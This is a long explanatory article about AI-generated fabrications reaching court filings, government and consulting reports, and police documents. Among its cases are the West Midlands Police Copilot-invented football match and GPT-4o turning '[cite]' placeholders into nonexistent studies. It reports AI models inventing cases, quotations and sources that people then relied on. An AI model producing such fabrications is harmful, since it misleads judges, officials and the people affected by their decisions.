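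Even a judge who investigates often can't find out where the text came from. The list names no AI tool in 466 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers, about four out of five. By Vaquill's count, roughly 30 to 40 of the others name a product sold specifically to lawyers.

Charlotin's quarterly count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools for the fall, but part of it is probably due to delays in finding cases. His list grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, yet only 117 of its cases belong to the quarter that began on 1 October, so at least 33 of the additions must be older. The figures for earlier quarters will likely keep rising. A shift from invented cases to misrepresented ones, which are harder to notice, would also lower the count.

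Charlotin doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem for the courts. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. Two thousand is a small number compared with all American litigation. Social Science Space makes the same comparison, but adds that invented law is dangerous because of the cases nobody detects. Lee writes that he was wrong to expect better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

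### The special master who was nearly persuaded

The opposing lawyers gave the warning in *Mata*, but in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, it came from Michael Wilner, who had to decide the point. The court had appointed Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, an outsider who handles part of a case on a judge's behalf. His order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) describes how the errors reached him.

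A lawyer at the firm Ellis George used several AI tools to write an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, a firm working on the same side. They copied the research into the brief. They didn't know that AI had produced it and didn't ask, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities didn't exist. The brief also attributed to a real decision a long quotation that strongly supported the plaintiff's position but doesn't appear in that decision.

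Wilner read the brief, was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by its authorities, and looked them up to learn more. When he couldn't confirm two of them, he emailed the lawyers. K&L Gates sent a new version the same day without those two citations and thanked him for catching them. The new version still contained about half a dozen AI errors. He learned that the lawyers had used AI only after he ordered a fuller explanation. He wrote that he had come close to putting the invented material into a judicial order.

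The second version is more worrying because the firm knew by then that something was wrong with the research, yet treated the two bad citations as isolated slips. Anyone who knew about the outline would have suspected all 27, but K&L Gates had not been told where the text came from.

Well-resourced firms have filed AI errors too, not just overstretched lawyers working alone. K&L Gates had the staff to check a ten-page brief. In April 2026 AI errors turned up in a filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms on Wall Street. Public lawyers have made the same mistake. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, apparently after an internet search returned an AI answer. Two judges found her explanation unsatisfactory.

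### Invented law in the court's own orders

In Georgia, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two cases that do not exist, according to Judge Watkins's (2025) appeal ruling in *Shahid v. Esaam*. A husband had obtained a divorce in 2022 after notifying his wife only by publishing a notice. She had moved to Texas, and she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. The order denied her request.

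The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited the same two cases in her own filing, and she appears to have drafted the order as well. American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft the order, which saves time. Here, it meant that text from a party's filing could go directly into a ruling and gain the court's authority.

The wife pointed out the fake cases in her appeal. Lynch didn't address this in reply, but cited 15 cases, 11 of them invented or irrelevant, and used one of the invented ones to ask that the wife pay the husband's legal fees. The appeals court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could. It made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order, and said it could only speculate that AI had written the brief.

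The wife might easily have lost her appeal because she had supplied no transcript of the trial court's hearing. Without one, an appeals court normally presumes that the judge followed the law. She overcame that presumption because the fake cases were visible in the order itself, but she might not have if the order had misrepresented a source instead.

In two federal cases in the summer of 2025, the AI text came from the judge's own office. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued an order on 20 July that named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people with no connection to the case, according to MeriTalk. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey issued a decision in a securities lawsuit on 30 June that attributed false quotations to the defendants. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that both judges withdrew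 the rulings after litigants pointed out the errors.

The explanations became public only because Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges that October. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information about the case. Fox News' *Federal judges acknowledge court ruling errors* quotes a letter in which Neals blamed a law school intern who had used ChatGPT for research without telling anyone, against the rules of his office. Both rulings were released without the usual review, according to TribLive.

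We have only the judges' word for how this happened, and both attribute the mistake to a junior member of staff, much as the lawyers did. Wingate's office normally runs citation-checking tools on its drafts, but such tools are designed to check references to law, so they would not have revealed that the people named in the order had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The litigants noticed this because they knew the facts of the case.

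### When the expert cites invented papers

Judges also rely on expert witnesses, who usually cite scientific papers, which a judge can't look up in a legal database. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to a Minnesota law against deepfakes in elections, the state defended the law with a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. He also worked on the experiments on generated personal profiles and the survey of workslop.

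In November 2024 Hancock admitted that his declaration cited two studies that didn't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. He explained, according to the law firm Dechert (2024), that he had written bullet points and asked GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, to turn them into paragraphs. He had put "[cite]" in the bullet points to remind himself to add a reference later. The model apparently treated this as an instruction and replaced the reminder with references, which removed the only sign that a source was missing.

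The people challenging the law found the fake studies and asked the judge to exclude the declaration. She did, although she didn't dispute that Hancock was qualified. GovTech reported that he had charged $600 an hour for the work. His expertise made the declaration persuasive, but it didn't ensure that anybody had checked the references.

In a later case in Washington State, the text went the other way, from lawyer to expert. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes a lawyer who eventually conceded that she had helped prepare her experts' reports and that two AI tools had produced the false citations in them. The experts apparently didn't verify the citations either. The judge therefore received a lawyer's chatbot research as the opinion of independent specialists, and the court excluded it.

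### Invented cases in the legal databases

When a judge exposes an invented case, the published opinion usually names it, and the name then enters legal research databases. Castel attached the entire fake *Varghese* opinion, marked as not to be cited, to his ruling in *Mata*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis both included the full text at first and added links to the citations in it. Within a few days, both companies replaced the text with an image and added a disclaimer.

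Westlaw now puts a notice at the top of decisions that discuss invented citations, explaining that the citations are unverified, were probably generated by AI tools that a party or its lawyer used, and "are not attributable to the Court". The citations stay in the text because they are part of the official record, but without links. Lexis is introducing a similar notice with a warning symbol, and plans to add an explanation of what is wrong with each suspect citation. On both services, the software has occasionally linked an invented case to the real case with the same volume and page number. A hurried reader who clicks such a link sees a real decision and may assume the citation is sound.

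So far there is little sign that later courts mistake the exposed fakes for law. On either service, *Mata* has more than 260 citations in other decisions, while *Varghese* has one, in a 2026 ruling where the court disciplined another lawyer and mentioned *Varghese* as a warning. But the lawyers who defended Schwartz's firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases among the authorities in the first version of their own brief, and had to correct it.

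The notices don't cover every decision. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put its notice on 889 and Westlaw had put its own on 797. Some of the missing decisions may not be in those databases. Readers who find an opinion elsewhere may see no notice, and Schwartz's firm subscribed to neither service. More importantly, the publishers can label an invented case only after somebody has identified it. Westlaw's notice is also worded for rulings that discuss somebody else's mistake. If a judge relies on an invented case and nobody notices, the citation looks like any other in a genuine ruling, and a later lawyer can quote it in good faith.

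### Who pays for the checking?

*Lacey* shows unusually clearly what invented citations cost the people who receive them, because Wilner, unlike a public judge, charged for his time. He put the cost of reading the faulty briefs, writing the orders and holding a hearing at about $26,100. The insurer had advanced that money, and the two law firms had to pay it back. At five minutes per citation, checking all 27 before filing would have taken a little over two hours.

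The insurer's lawyers had also spent nearly $25,000 on their own brief and the hearing. Wilner made the plaintiff's law firms pay $5,000 of that. The insurer bore the rest, although it would have needed a brief in any case. The plaintiff owed none of the money, but Wilner refused to consider her side's briefs and denied her the documents she had asked for. He acknowledged that she would bear the consequences of her lawyers' actions even though she was not at fault.

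Penalties may make lawyers more careful, but they rarely repay everyone who did the checking. In *Mata* the $5,000 went to the court, and Avianca's lawyers, who had searched for the invented cases, did not ask for their costs. In Georgia the wife had to win an appeal just to have her original request heard again, three years after the divorce. When a public judge's staff spend a day looking for a case that doesn't exist, taxpayers pay for that time and other people's cases are delayed.

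### How reliable is the other side?

Courts are probably better than most institutions at catching invented sources. Each side has a paid opponent who gains from finding its mistakes, while few consultants' reports face such an opponent. Anyone with a good database can look up a published case by its citation in a minute, and the judge can then demand an explanation. Avianca's lawyers, the people who challenged the Minnesota law, and the litigants before Neals and Wingate all caught errors in this way.

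But this check depends on the opponent having time and opportunity. In *Lacey*, both sides filed their briefs simultaneously, so the insurer's lawyers couldn't warn Wilner before he read the invented cases. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a dispute over an unpaid judgment, the plaintiff's lawyers had the other side's brief but didn't mention its invented cases. The court found them through its own research and asked the plaintiff's lawyers why they hadn't. In Georgia, nobody stopped the two fake cases before the trial judge signed the order.

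Opposing lawyers may also be relying on AI. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports on a judge who removed lawyers from a case after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue it. If each side has a chatbot do its reading, the judge may be the first to check the papers independently.

All these failures eventually came to light, so they show that the check can fail but not how often. It probably works best on a fabricated reference in a well-funded dispute, where the opponent looks up everything and a missing case is impossible to explain away. A misrepresented source can pass for ordinary advocacy, since lawyers also stretch precedents when they don't use AI. Wilner noted that the invented material in *Lacey* described the law nearly right, which gives readers less reason to be suspicious.

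An opponent is least able to check citations without a lawyer. People without lawyers filed the errors in most of the entries on both the American and the British lists, and many people who receive such filings have no lawyer either. Someone contesting a dismissal or a debt alone may not have a subscription to a legal database or know that a citation in a lawyer's letter could be false. The judge may then be the only person able to check.

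## How have invented sources reached consulting and government reports?

Unlike a court filing, a government report has no opposing side to check its citations. The officials who commissioned it read the draft, often close to a deadline. After publication, ministers, campaigners and other officials may quote it for years. The best-documented case of AI errors getting through this process is an Australian report, because two government departments later released their correspondence with the consultants who wrote it.

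### A review of welfare penalties

Australia can suspend welfare payments to jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations, under a set of rules and software called the Targeted Compliance Framework. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte for A$440,000 (about US$290,000) to check whether the software matched the law. The department had good reason to be careful, because an earlier automated scheme, robodebt, had demanded money from welfare recipients without a lawful basis. In 2019 the government conceded a court case brought by one of those recipients, Deanna Amato.

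DEWR checked the draft. In emails that DEWR (2025) released under freedom-of-information law, an official sent Deloitte 12 corrections on 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due. Nine concerned broken links and three concerned page numbers, so somebody had evidently clicked through the footnotes. But the invented sources that came to light later were books and journal articles cited in the usual legal style, without web addresses, so they had no links to check.

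The report went online that month. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which campaigns for people on low incomes, pointed to it when it urged the government to stop the whole system immediately. One of the report's footnotes cited a 2021 policy brief by ACOSS itself, which DEWR staff later could not find. The footnote said the author had a copy on file, so the brief may exist, but an ordinary reader couldn't have checked.

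Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, became suspicious of a book the report attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He told the Associated Press that he had never heard of the book and that its title sounded preposterous. Burton Crawford confirmed that it did not exist. Rudge alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025), and on 22 August the *Australian Financial Review* sent questions to DEWR and Deloitte.

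Five days later the newspaper reported a worse problem. The report quoted two sentences about the evidence officials need before they claim a debt, and attributed them to "Justice Davis" in paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's order in the Amato case. The judge's name is Davies, the order has no paragraph 25 or 26, and the quoted words appear nowhere in it. The case number Deloitte gave in three places belongs to an unrelated migration case.

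Deloitte explained the errors on 2 September in a letter to the Department of Finance (2025), which oversees government contracts. At the end of the project, its team had used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own AI platform, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to "complete and format" draft citations according to a style guide. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. If a citation lacks a title or a page number, a model told to complete it will probably supply one, much as GPT-4o filled in the "[cite]" reminders in Jeff Hancock's declaration.

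However, Deloitte said it had also given the AI the complete list of sources. It is hard to see how formatting a complete list could produce a book that doesn't exist, cited in six footnotes with six different page ranges. Perhaps the drafts lacked evidence in places, or perhaps somebody had used AI earlier, but the letters don't establish what happened.

Deloitte also told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR of the cause of the errors. In a reply that DEWR (2025) later released, deputy secretary Tania Rishniw wrote that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never told her department that AI had caused them. She asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 per cent of the fee. A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded it.

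A corrected version appeared on 3 October, the Friday before a long weekend in much of Australia, with the reference list cut from 141 entries to 127. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, noticed that this version was also the first to mention AI, in its section on methods. The passage described a tool that DEWR had approved for analysing the software's code. Deloitte had blamed the errors on formatting work earlier that month, but its covering letter mentioned no new passage about that work. Rudge took the passage on methods as a confession that AI had done the core analysis and caused the errors. This contradicts Deloitte's own account of the errors, so the late disclosure seems to have misled even Rudge, who knew the report's faults better than any other reader.

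### Do the findings still stand?

Organisations caught with invented sources nearly always say that their findings are unaffected. Deloitte wrote on 22 August that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list and in no way affected the content. Five weeks later it conceded that the summary of the Amato case, in the main text on page 58, had also contained errors, but again said that the findings were unaffected. DEWR publicly told Tadros and Karp that the substance and the recommendations had not changed. But Rishniw had written to Deloitte that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations".

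The defence is reasonable for part of the report. Deloitte's evidence about the software came from its code, internal documents and interviews with staff, so a finding that the program suspended somebody's payments by mistake doesn't depend on whether Burton Crawford wrote a book about it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, had also found serious legal failings in the system about a week before Deloitte's report came out, and ACOSS cited both the Ombudsman and Deloitte.

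The defence is weaker for what the report said about law and policy. Its recommendation for an overall strategy to manage the system cited an article by Terry Carney, a welfare law scholar, under a title that doesn't exist. The newspaper reported that the real article argued against the kind of approach Deloitte was using it to support. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic in nature" and misguided, because its proposal would allow more human judgment. It may be right about that, but whether Carney's article supports the recommendation is a question of content rather than formatting.

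Sometimes a writer draws a conclusion from a study. If the study turns out not to exist, the reason for the conclusion is gone. At other times the writer already holds the conclusion, from other evidence or from general experience, and adds a reference because official reports are expected to have them. That conclusion may be well supported or not supported at all, but removing the reference doesn't change its support.

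Deloitte's list of replacements suggests that it added many of its references after writing the sentences they were meant to support. For all six footnotes to the invented Burton Crawford book, it proposed the same real book chapter, without page numbers. It replaced an invented article by Carolyn Adams on lessons from the social security system with a real article by Adams about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office. If a sentence can stay the same when its source changes that much, it probably never depended on the source. This supports Deloitte's claim that the findings were unaffected, but it also means that Deloitte had presented those sentences to the government as backed by published research when apparently nobody had checked whether they were.

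The invented quotation is different because it was itself a statement about the law. A reader who knew nothing about robodebt would have believed that a federal judge had said it. It also appeared in a report meant to check whether a welfare system followed the law.

### Six other reports

Similar errors have appeared in reports by another branch of Deloitte, by a rival firm, and by public bodies that wrote their own.

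| Report | Who wrote and approved it | Who was meant to rely on it | Who found the errors | Faulty sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health staffing plan, Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada (May 2025) | Deloitte wrote it; the provincial health department published it | Officials planning ten years of hiring | A local news site | At least 4 invented |
| *Make America Healthy Again*, United States (May 2025) | A presidential commission; the White House released it | Officials preparing a strategy on children's health | A news site | At least 7 invented, out of more than 500 |
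| School report, Tromsø, Norway (2025) | The municipal administration | Councillors and parents | Journalists | 11 of 18 not found |
| Cyber threat report, European Union (2025) | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Companies and national authorities | University researchers in Germany | 26 of 492 footnotes faulty |
| Report on AI agents (October 2025) | KPMG | Its clients and other businesses | A company that sells AI detection tools | 40 of 45 inaccurate or too vague to trace |
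| Draft national AI policy, South Africa (April 2026) | The communications department; the cabinet cleared it for comment | Members of the public, and later lawmakers | A news site | At least 6 of 67 invented |

The counts in the last column can't be used to rank the reports, because the people counting used different standards. "Invented" is a stricter test than "faulty", and "at least" often means that someone stopped counting before checking everything. In every row, though, outsiders found the errors after the responsible body had approved the text. This is partly a selection effect, because the public doesn't hear about errors that officials catch in a draft.

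The Canadian plan, which cost nearly C$1.6 million and runs to 526 pages, relied on doubtful references for claims about staffing costs. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* traced four of its citations and the claims they supported. The plan cited a study of nurses in rural areas for the claim that financial incentives for existing staff save money, because recruiting and training new employees costs more. Martha MacLeod, one of the study's supposed authors, said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis and never had the financial data for one. The plan cited another study for the claim that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, named as one of its authors, said the paper did not exist and that she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

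Both claims could still be true, and presumably nobody questioned them because many managers would find them plausible. But they concern money, in a plan that CTV News says was meant to guide a decade of hiring. Without the two studies, the reader has only Deloitte's word for them. The plan also cited a third invented paper for the claim that respiratory therapists felt more stress during the pandemic. Hardly anyone would dispute that claim, so the plan loses little without the citation.

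Deloitte Canada told The Independent (*Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*) that it had used AI only to support "a small number of research citations", and that the corrections did not affect the findings. In August 2026 the health department gave a better version of the same defence. It told Brake (*Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, 2026) that the plan's lasting value was its model for forecasting how many workers each occupation would need, and that the citations had not affected the model. That may well be true, but it is a reason to trust only the forecasts, not the advice on incentives and recruitment.

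Brake also obtained emails about how the province first answered questions from the press. A draft statement carried a note that the health minister, the deputy minister and "Deloitte" had approved it. The department later said it had consulted Deloitte only about the review's timetable. The minister rejected that draft and wrote her own. Still, a client that has paid for and published a report has its own reasons to defend the findings, so its agreement with the consultant is weak evidence that they are sound.

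KPMG could hardly have used this defence, because the errors were in the examples that made up its report. *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* described how organisations were using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Decoder reported that the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed the report's claims about them. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. The report had been public for more than seven months, from late October 2025 until 12 June 2026, when the detection company GPTZero published its findings.

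GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* reported that only five of the 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources. Of the other 40, 28 altered the title of a real source or added false details to it, and 12 were too vague for anyone to tell whether the source existed, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. A patient reader could probably have found many of those 28 sources. GPTZero profits when people worry about such errors, although the *Financial Times* verified its findings. The denials from the four organisations are stronger evidence than the count, because each organisation knows what AI it uses. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI use in the report remains unconfirmed.

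The American report also misrepresented real sources, which damaged its argument more than the invented ones did. The report covered the causes of chronic illness in American children, and President Trump had ordered that a strategy based on it follow within months. The news site NOTUS found seven cited studies that did not appear to exist. Mariana Figueiro, a sleep researcher whose work was cited, told NOTUS that the report drew inaccurate conclusions about her study and named the wrong journal, and that her participants had been college students, not children. The White House referred to formatting issues, and the health department said that the substance of the report remained the same. The journal's name could be corrected as a formatting issue, but the use of a study of college students as evidence about children could not. The government did not confirm that anyone had used AI, though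 some of the web addresses in the report contained traces of a chatbot, which suggested that someone had.

Tromsø's report had the highest share of missing sources. Reporters could not find 11 of the 18. The municipality had used the report to support a plan to close local schools, and parents were asked to respond to the research behind it. With so few sources left, nobody could reasonably say that the research still supported the plan, whatever the other arguments for it, such as cost or falling pupil numbers.

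The claim that a report's findings hold up despite invented sources is most plausible for ENISA's report, which describes attacks on computer systems and had about 95 per cent of its footnotes in order. The agency told *Der Spiegel* that it had used AI for minor editing. Deloitte gave a similar explanation in Australia, and Maxim Topaz had a similar experience when his manuscript gained a fake source during a final polish. Errors at this rate are easy to miss. An ENISA official who checked ten footnotes at random before publication would have had about a 58 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong.

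On 10 April 2026, South Africa's communications department published for public comment a draft policy on how the country would govern AI. The news site News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 sources were invented. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole draft. He said the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and that this was more than a technical matter because it had damaged the policy's credibility. He promised consequences for those responsible for the drafting and quality control.

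By the numbers, this was not the worst case in the table, and the six sources may have had little influence on the proposals. But a draft is relatively easy to withdraw because no one has acted on it yet. A government that has paid for a finished report, or a firm that hopes for the next contract, has much more to lose by admitting that the work must be redone. We should therefore expect them to say that the findings are unaffected, whether or not that is true.

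### What can an outsider check?

Outsiders can usually check only the published sources in such a report. The footnotes in Deloitte's Australian report also cited interview records and internal documents by code, such as "MR18", with a note that they were "held on file". When DEWR staff went through each reference that August, they marked the interview records as accurate but noted that the public could not see them. The Canadian forecasting model is similarly hard to check, because readers need its data and assumptions as well as its results to judge it.

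Errors in the visible references therefore raise doubts about the evidence that outsiders can't inspect, because the same people handled both. In a letter of apology to the head of DEWR, Deloitte's chief executive in Australia, Joanne Gorton, admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The hidden evidence may be fine if AI really touched only the citations and one case summary, but outsiders have to take Deloitte's word for that, and its checks had just failed. The Department of Finance evidently saw this problem. It asked Deloitte how it knew that similar errors had not gone undetected in its other work, and wrote to every federal agency that had hired the firm in the past year, according to Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025).

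Staff at DEWR, the client, carefully recorded whether they could find each source and whether its details were right, but their spreadsheet had no column for whether the source supported the sentence citing it. They flagged an incorrect number given for a 2017 Ombudsman's report in three footnotes but passed the same number as accurate in two others.

Corrections are also hard for outsiders to follow. Rishniw had asked for a public statement explaining what had changed and how Deloitte had verified the sources. The web page for the new version, DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), mentioned only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", although Deloitte had told the department that it had also rewritten the summary of the Amato case. Deloitte had sent the department copies of this revision with every change marked, in an email headed "Not for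 distribution". To see the changes in 2025, a member of the public needed to have saved the original report and compared the two versions line by line. DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections".

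## What happens when the error enters police or medical documents?

Outsiders exposed the errors in the consultants' reports by checking the footnotes. Police reports and medical notes have few references to check. They describe events that only a few people witnessed, such as an arrest or a ten-minute consultation. The person described may be the only one who could spot a mistake, and may never see the document.

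People who read a police report or medical record rarely repeat the work behind it. A prosecutor decides on charges partly from the officer's account, and a hospital doctor usually accepts the diagnoses already in a patient's record. That is sensible as long as the officer was there and the earlier doctor examined the patient, but if an AI model supplied the sentence, the reader is relying on an observation that nobody made.

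### A match that never took place

In September 2025 West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, was planning for a football match on 6 November between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, and staff wanted to know when Maccabi had last played in Britain. An officer found nothing in the national football policing database and tried Google. The force's intelligence manager also asked Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, on 5 September, according to a letter to Parliament from the chief constable, Guildford (2026). The research produced a supposed match between Maccabi and West Ham on 9 November 2023. West Ham played Olympiacos of Greece that day and have never played Maccabi.

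Maccabi had visited Chelsea and Stoke years earlier, and the national head of football policing later told MPs that the database held no reports of incidents from any visit. The lack of reports was informative, but Copilot invented a plausible fixture.

The intelligence manager emailed the result the same day to the silver commander, who is responsible for tactics and put it in his plan. On 17 September the manager also presented it at the first meeting of the gold commander, who sets the strategy. By 23 October it was in a written report for Birmingham's safety advisory group, a council-run panel that advises on event safety. Apparently nobody had looked up the score of the match in nearly seven weeks.

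The report reached people well beyond the panel. Somebody leaked it to the press. One officer told inspectors that the force had taken its key media messages from the report, so the public received parts of it too. The force also wrote a letter to MPs that repeated one of the report's disputed claims, that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had deliberately targeted Muslim communities in Amsterdam.

### What the police told Parliament

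Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, exposed the match as fictitious on 1 December in evidence to the Home Affairs Committee, the MPs who oversee policing. He had been at Maccabi's real match against Chelsea. He pointed out that a force that believed there had been a recent match in London should have asked the Metropolitan Police how the fans had behaved. Nobody had asked, and doing so would have exposed the error because the Metropolitan Police would have known of no such match.

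Craig Guildford, the chief constable, admitted the mistake that afternoon and attributed it to "social media scraping". When an MP suggested that it came from an AI search, he replied "not at all". He said the force hadn't called London because the item was irrelevant.

On 6 January 2026 he gave the Home Affairs Committee a different explanation, saying that an officer had simply googled it and that the force did not use AI. The chair asked whether he meant Google's own AI function, and he answered that he had been told it was just a Google search. But according to minutes quoted by The Jewish Chronicle, the force already had a written policy on who could use Copilot and for what.

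Inspectors found the true source by questioning the staff. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, says his team collected about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews. Sir Andy Cooke was then the chief inspector of constabulary, who reports on how well police forces work. Guildford told the inspectors, too, that nobody had used AI for the report. Another interviewee told them that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford learned of this on 9 January and corrected his evidence three days later.

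The MPs accepted that he had not misled them on purpose. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the evidence suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not initially told him about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He had passed on an assurance about the source, just as his staff had passed on the match.

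### How much weight did the false match carry?

The match probably had very little influence on the ban. The advisory group decided on 16 October to allow no away fans, after hearing police briefings that day and on 7 October. The match appeared only in the written report for a meeting on 24 October, which followed heavy public criticism of the decision. If the group had believed that Maccabi fans had visited London two years earlier without trouble, that would have counted slightly in the fans' favour.

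The later meeting still mattered because its chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" based on the report. The ban stayed in place. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report, and several were far more damaging to the fans than the invented match, especially those about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

| What the police wrote | What Cooke found |
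|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain against West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | An official Dutch report mentions one alleged assault on one driver |
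| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's assessment, with officers giving more weight to evidence that fitted their expectations. He found no sign that antisemitism had played a part. The Copilot search took place while the force was still planning to admit the away fans, so nobody invented the match to justify the ban. The plan changed after a video call with Dutch commanders on 1 October. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer who took handwritten notes threw them away after turning them into an email.

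AI may have done more harm through the claims about Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims also came from a Copilot query. It found that some of the questionable information in a police letter to the panel on 10 October, six days before the decision, came from an AI search. The committee didn't publicly identify these claims. In the letter to the committee, Cooke attributes only the match to AI, and some of the errors in the table may have other causes. Guildford, for instance, said the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption" about how many were needed over several days.

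Without the notes of the call or a list of the claims that came from AI, outsiders can't tell what Copilot contributed from what officers misheard or exaggerated. A claim about fans attacking taxi drivers looks like ordinary police intelligence, and no one can disprove it by checking a results page.

The written report also bypassed some of the force's own checks. Cooke found that some of its material had not gone through the dedicated intelligence structure, and that the commander in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing it. The panel was supposed to question the police case, but the MPs found that it had not challenged the evidence enough, even though the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The elected police and crime commissioner, who oversees the force, quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted the police account, yet told the MPs he was satisfied with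 the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence.

On 14 January the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in Guildford, as The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief behind Maccabi Tel Aviv ban* (2026) reported. Her reasons went well beyond AI and included the force's failure to consult the local Jewish community before the decision. Guildford retired within days. His temporary successor suspended use of Copilot across the force, according to The Jewish Chronicle.

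In August the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member got inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. These allegations may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. The inspectorate's full report, published in September, recommended that chief constables put firm quality checks on any intelligence prepared with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

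### Reports drafted from body-camera audio

The staff in Birmingham used a general-purpose assistant, apparently without permission. Some American police departments have instead bought AI software made for writing reports. The best-known product is Draft One, from Axon, a large supplier of body cameras. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, examined it in July 2025 using police records and Axon's manuals.

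Draft One uses a version of ChatGPT to turn the speech recorded by an officer's body camera into a report. It doesn't process the video. The draft contains bracketed gaps where the officer should add what the microphone missed, but the officer can delete them instead. The officer is supposed to correct mistakes, then signs a statement confirming that Draft One generated the report and that they have reviewed it and made it consistent with their own recollection. After the officer copies the text into the department's records system and closes the window, the draft disappears.

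Some errors in such drafts are easy to catch. The television station Fox 13 reported that police in Heber City, Utah, were testing AI report-writing software when it produced a draft in which an officer turned into a frog. The camera had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. EFF worries more about small misreadings. For example, a suspect might say "yeah" throughout a conversation just to show they are listening, and the software might treat one "yeah" as agreement with an accusation. The officer may not notice, especially if they tend to trust the software too much and have six more reports to write. Months later, the officer may reread the report before testifying and be unable to tell which details they remembered and which they had only approved in the draft.

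The Electronic Frontier Foundation's main objection is that nobody can tell afterwards which parts of a police report the officer wrote and which the AI wrote. The logs show that an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer changed. A supervisor therefore can't tell whether an officer edits drafts carefully or approves them unread, and a defence lawyer can't find out whether a disputed phrase came from the officer or the software. An officer who lied in a report could also blame the AI for the false statement.

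Departments may not know which of their reports involved Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires each report written with the software to acknowledge it, so the office could search for the name and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such acknowledgment to search for and told EFF that they couldn't produce a list. However, Axon had been tracking the reports internally and exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling with a similar request.

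Axon deletes the drafts on purpose. One of its product managers said at a public discussion that the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors. In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon responded to the criticism by saying that a human officer must edit, review and approve every report and remains fully responsible for it. The company added that Draft One follows long-standing police practice, in which departments keep only the final version. Another Axon employee made the same point by comparing Draft One to a word processor, saying that nobody expects an officer to save every draft.

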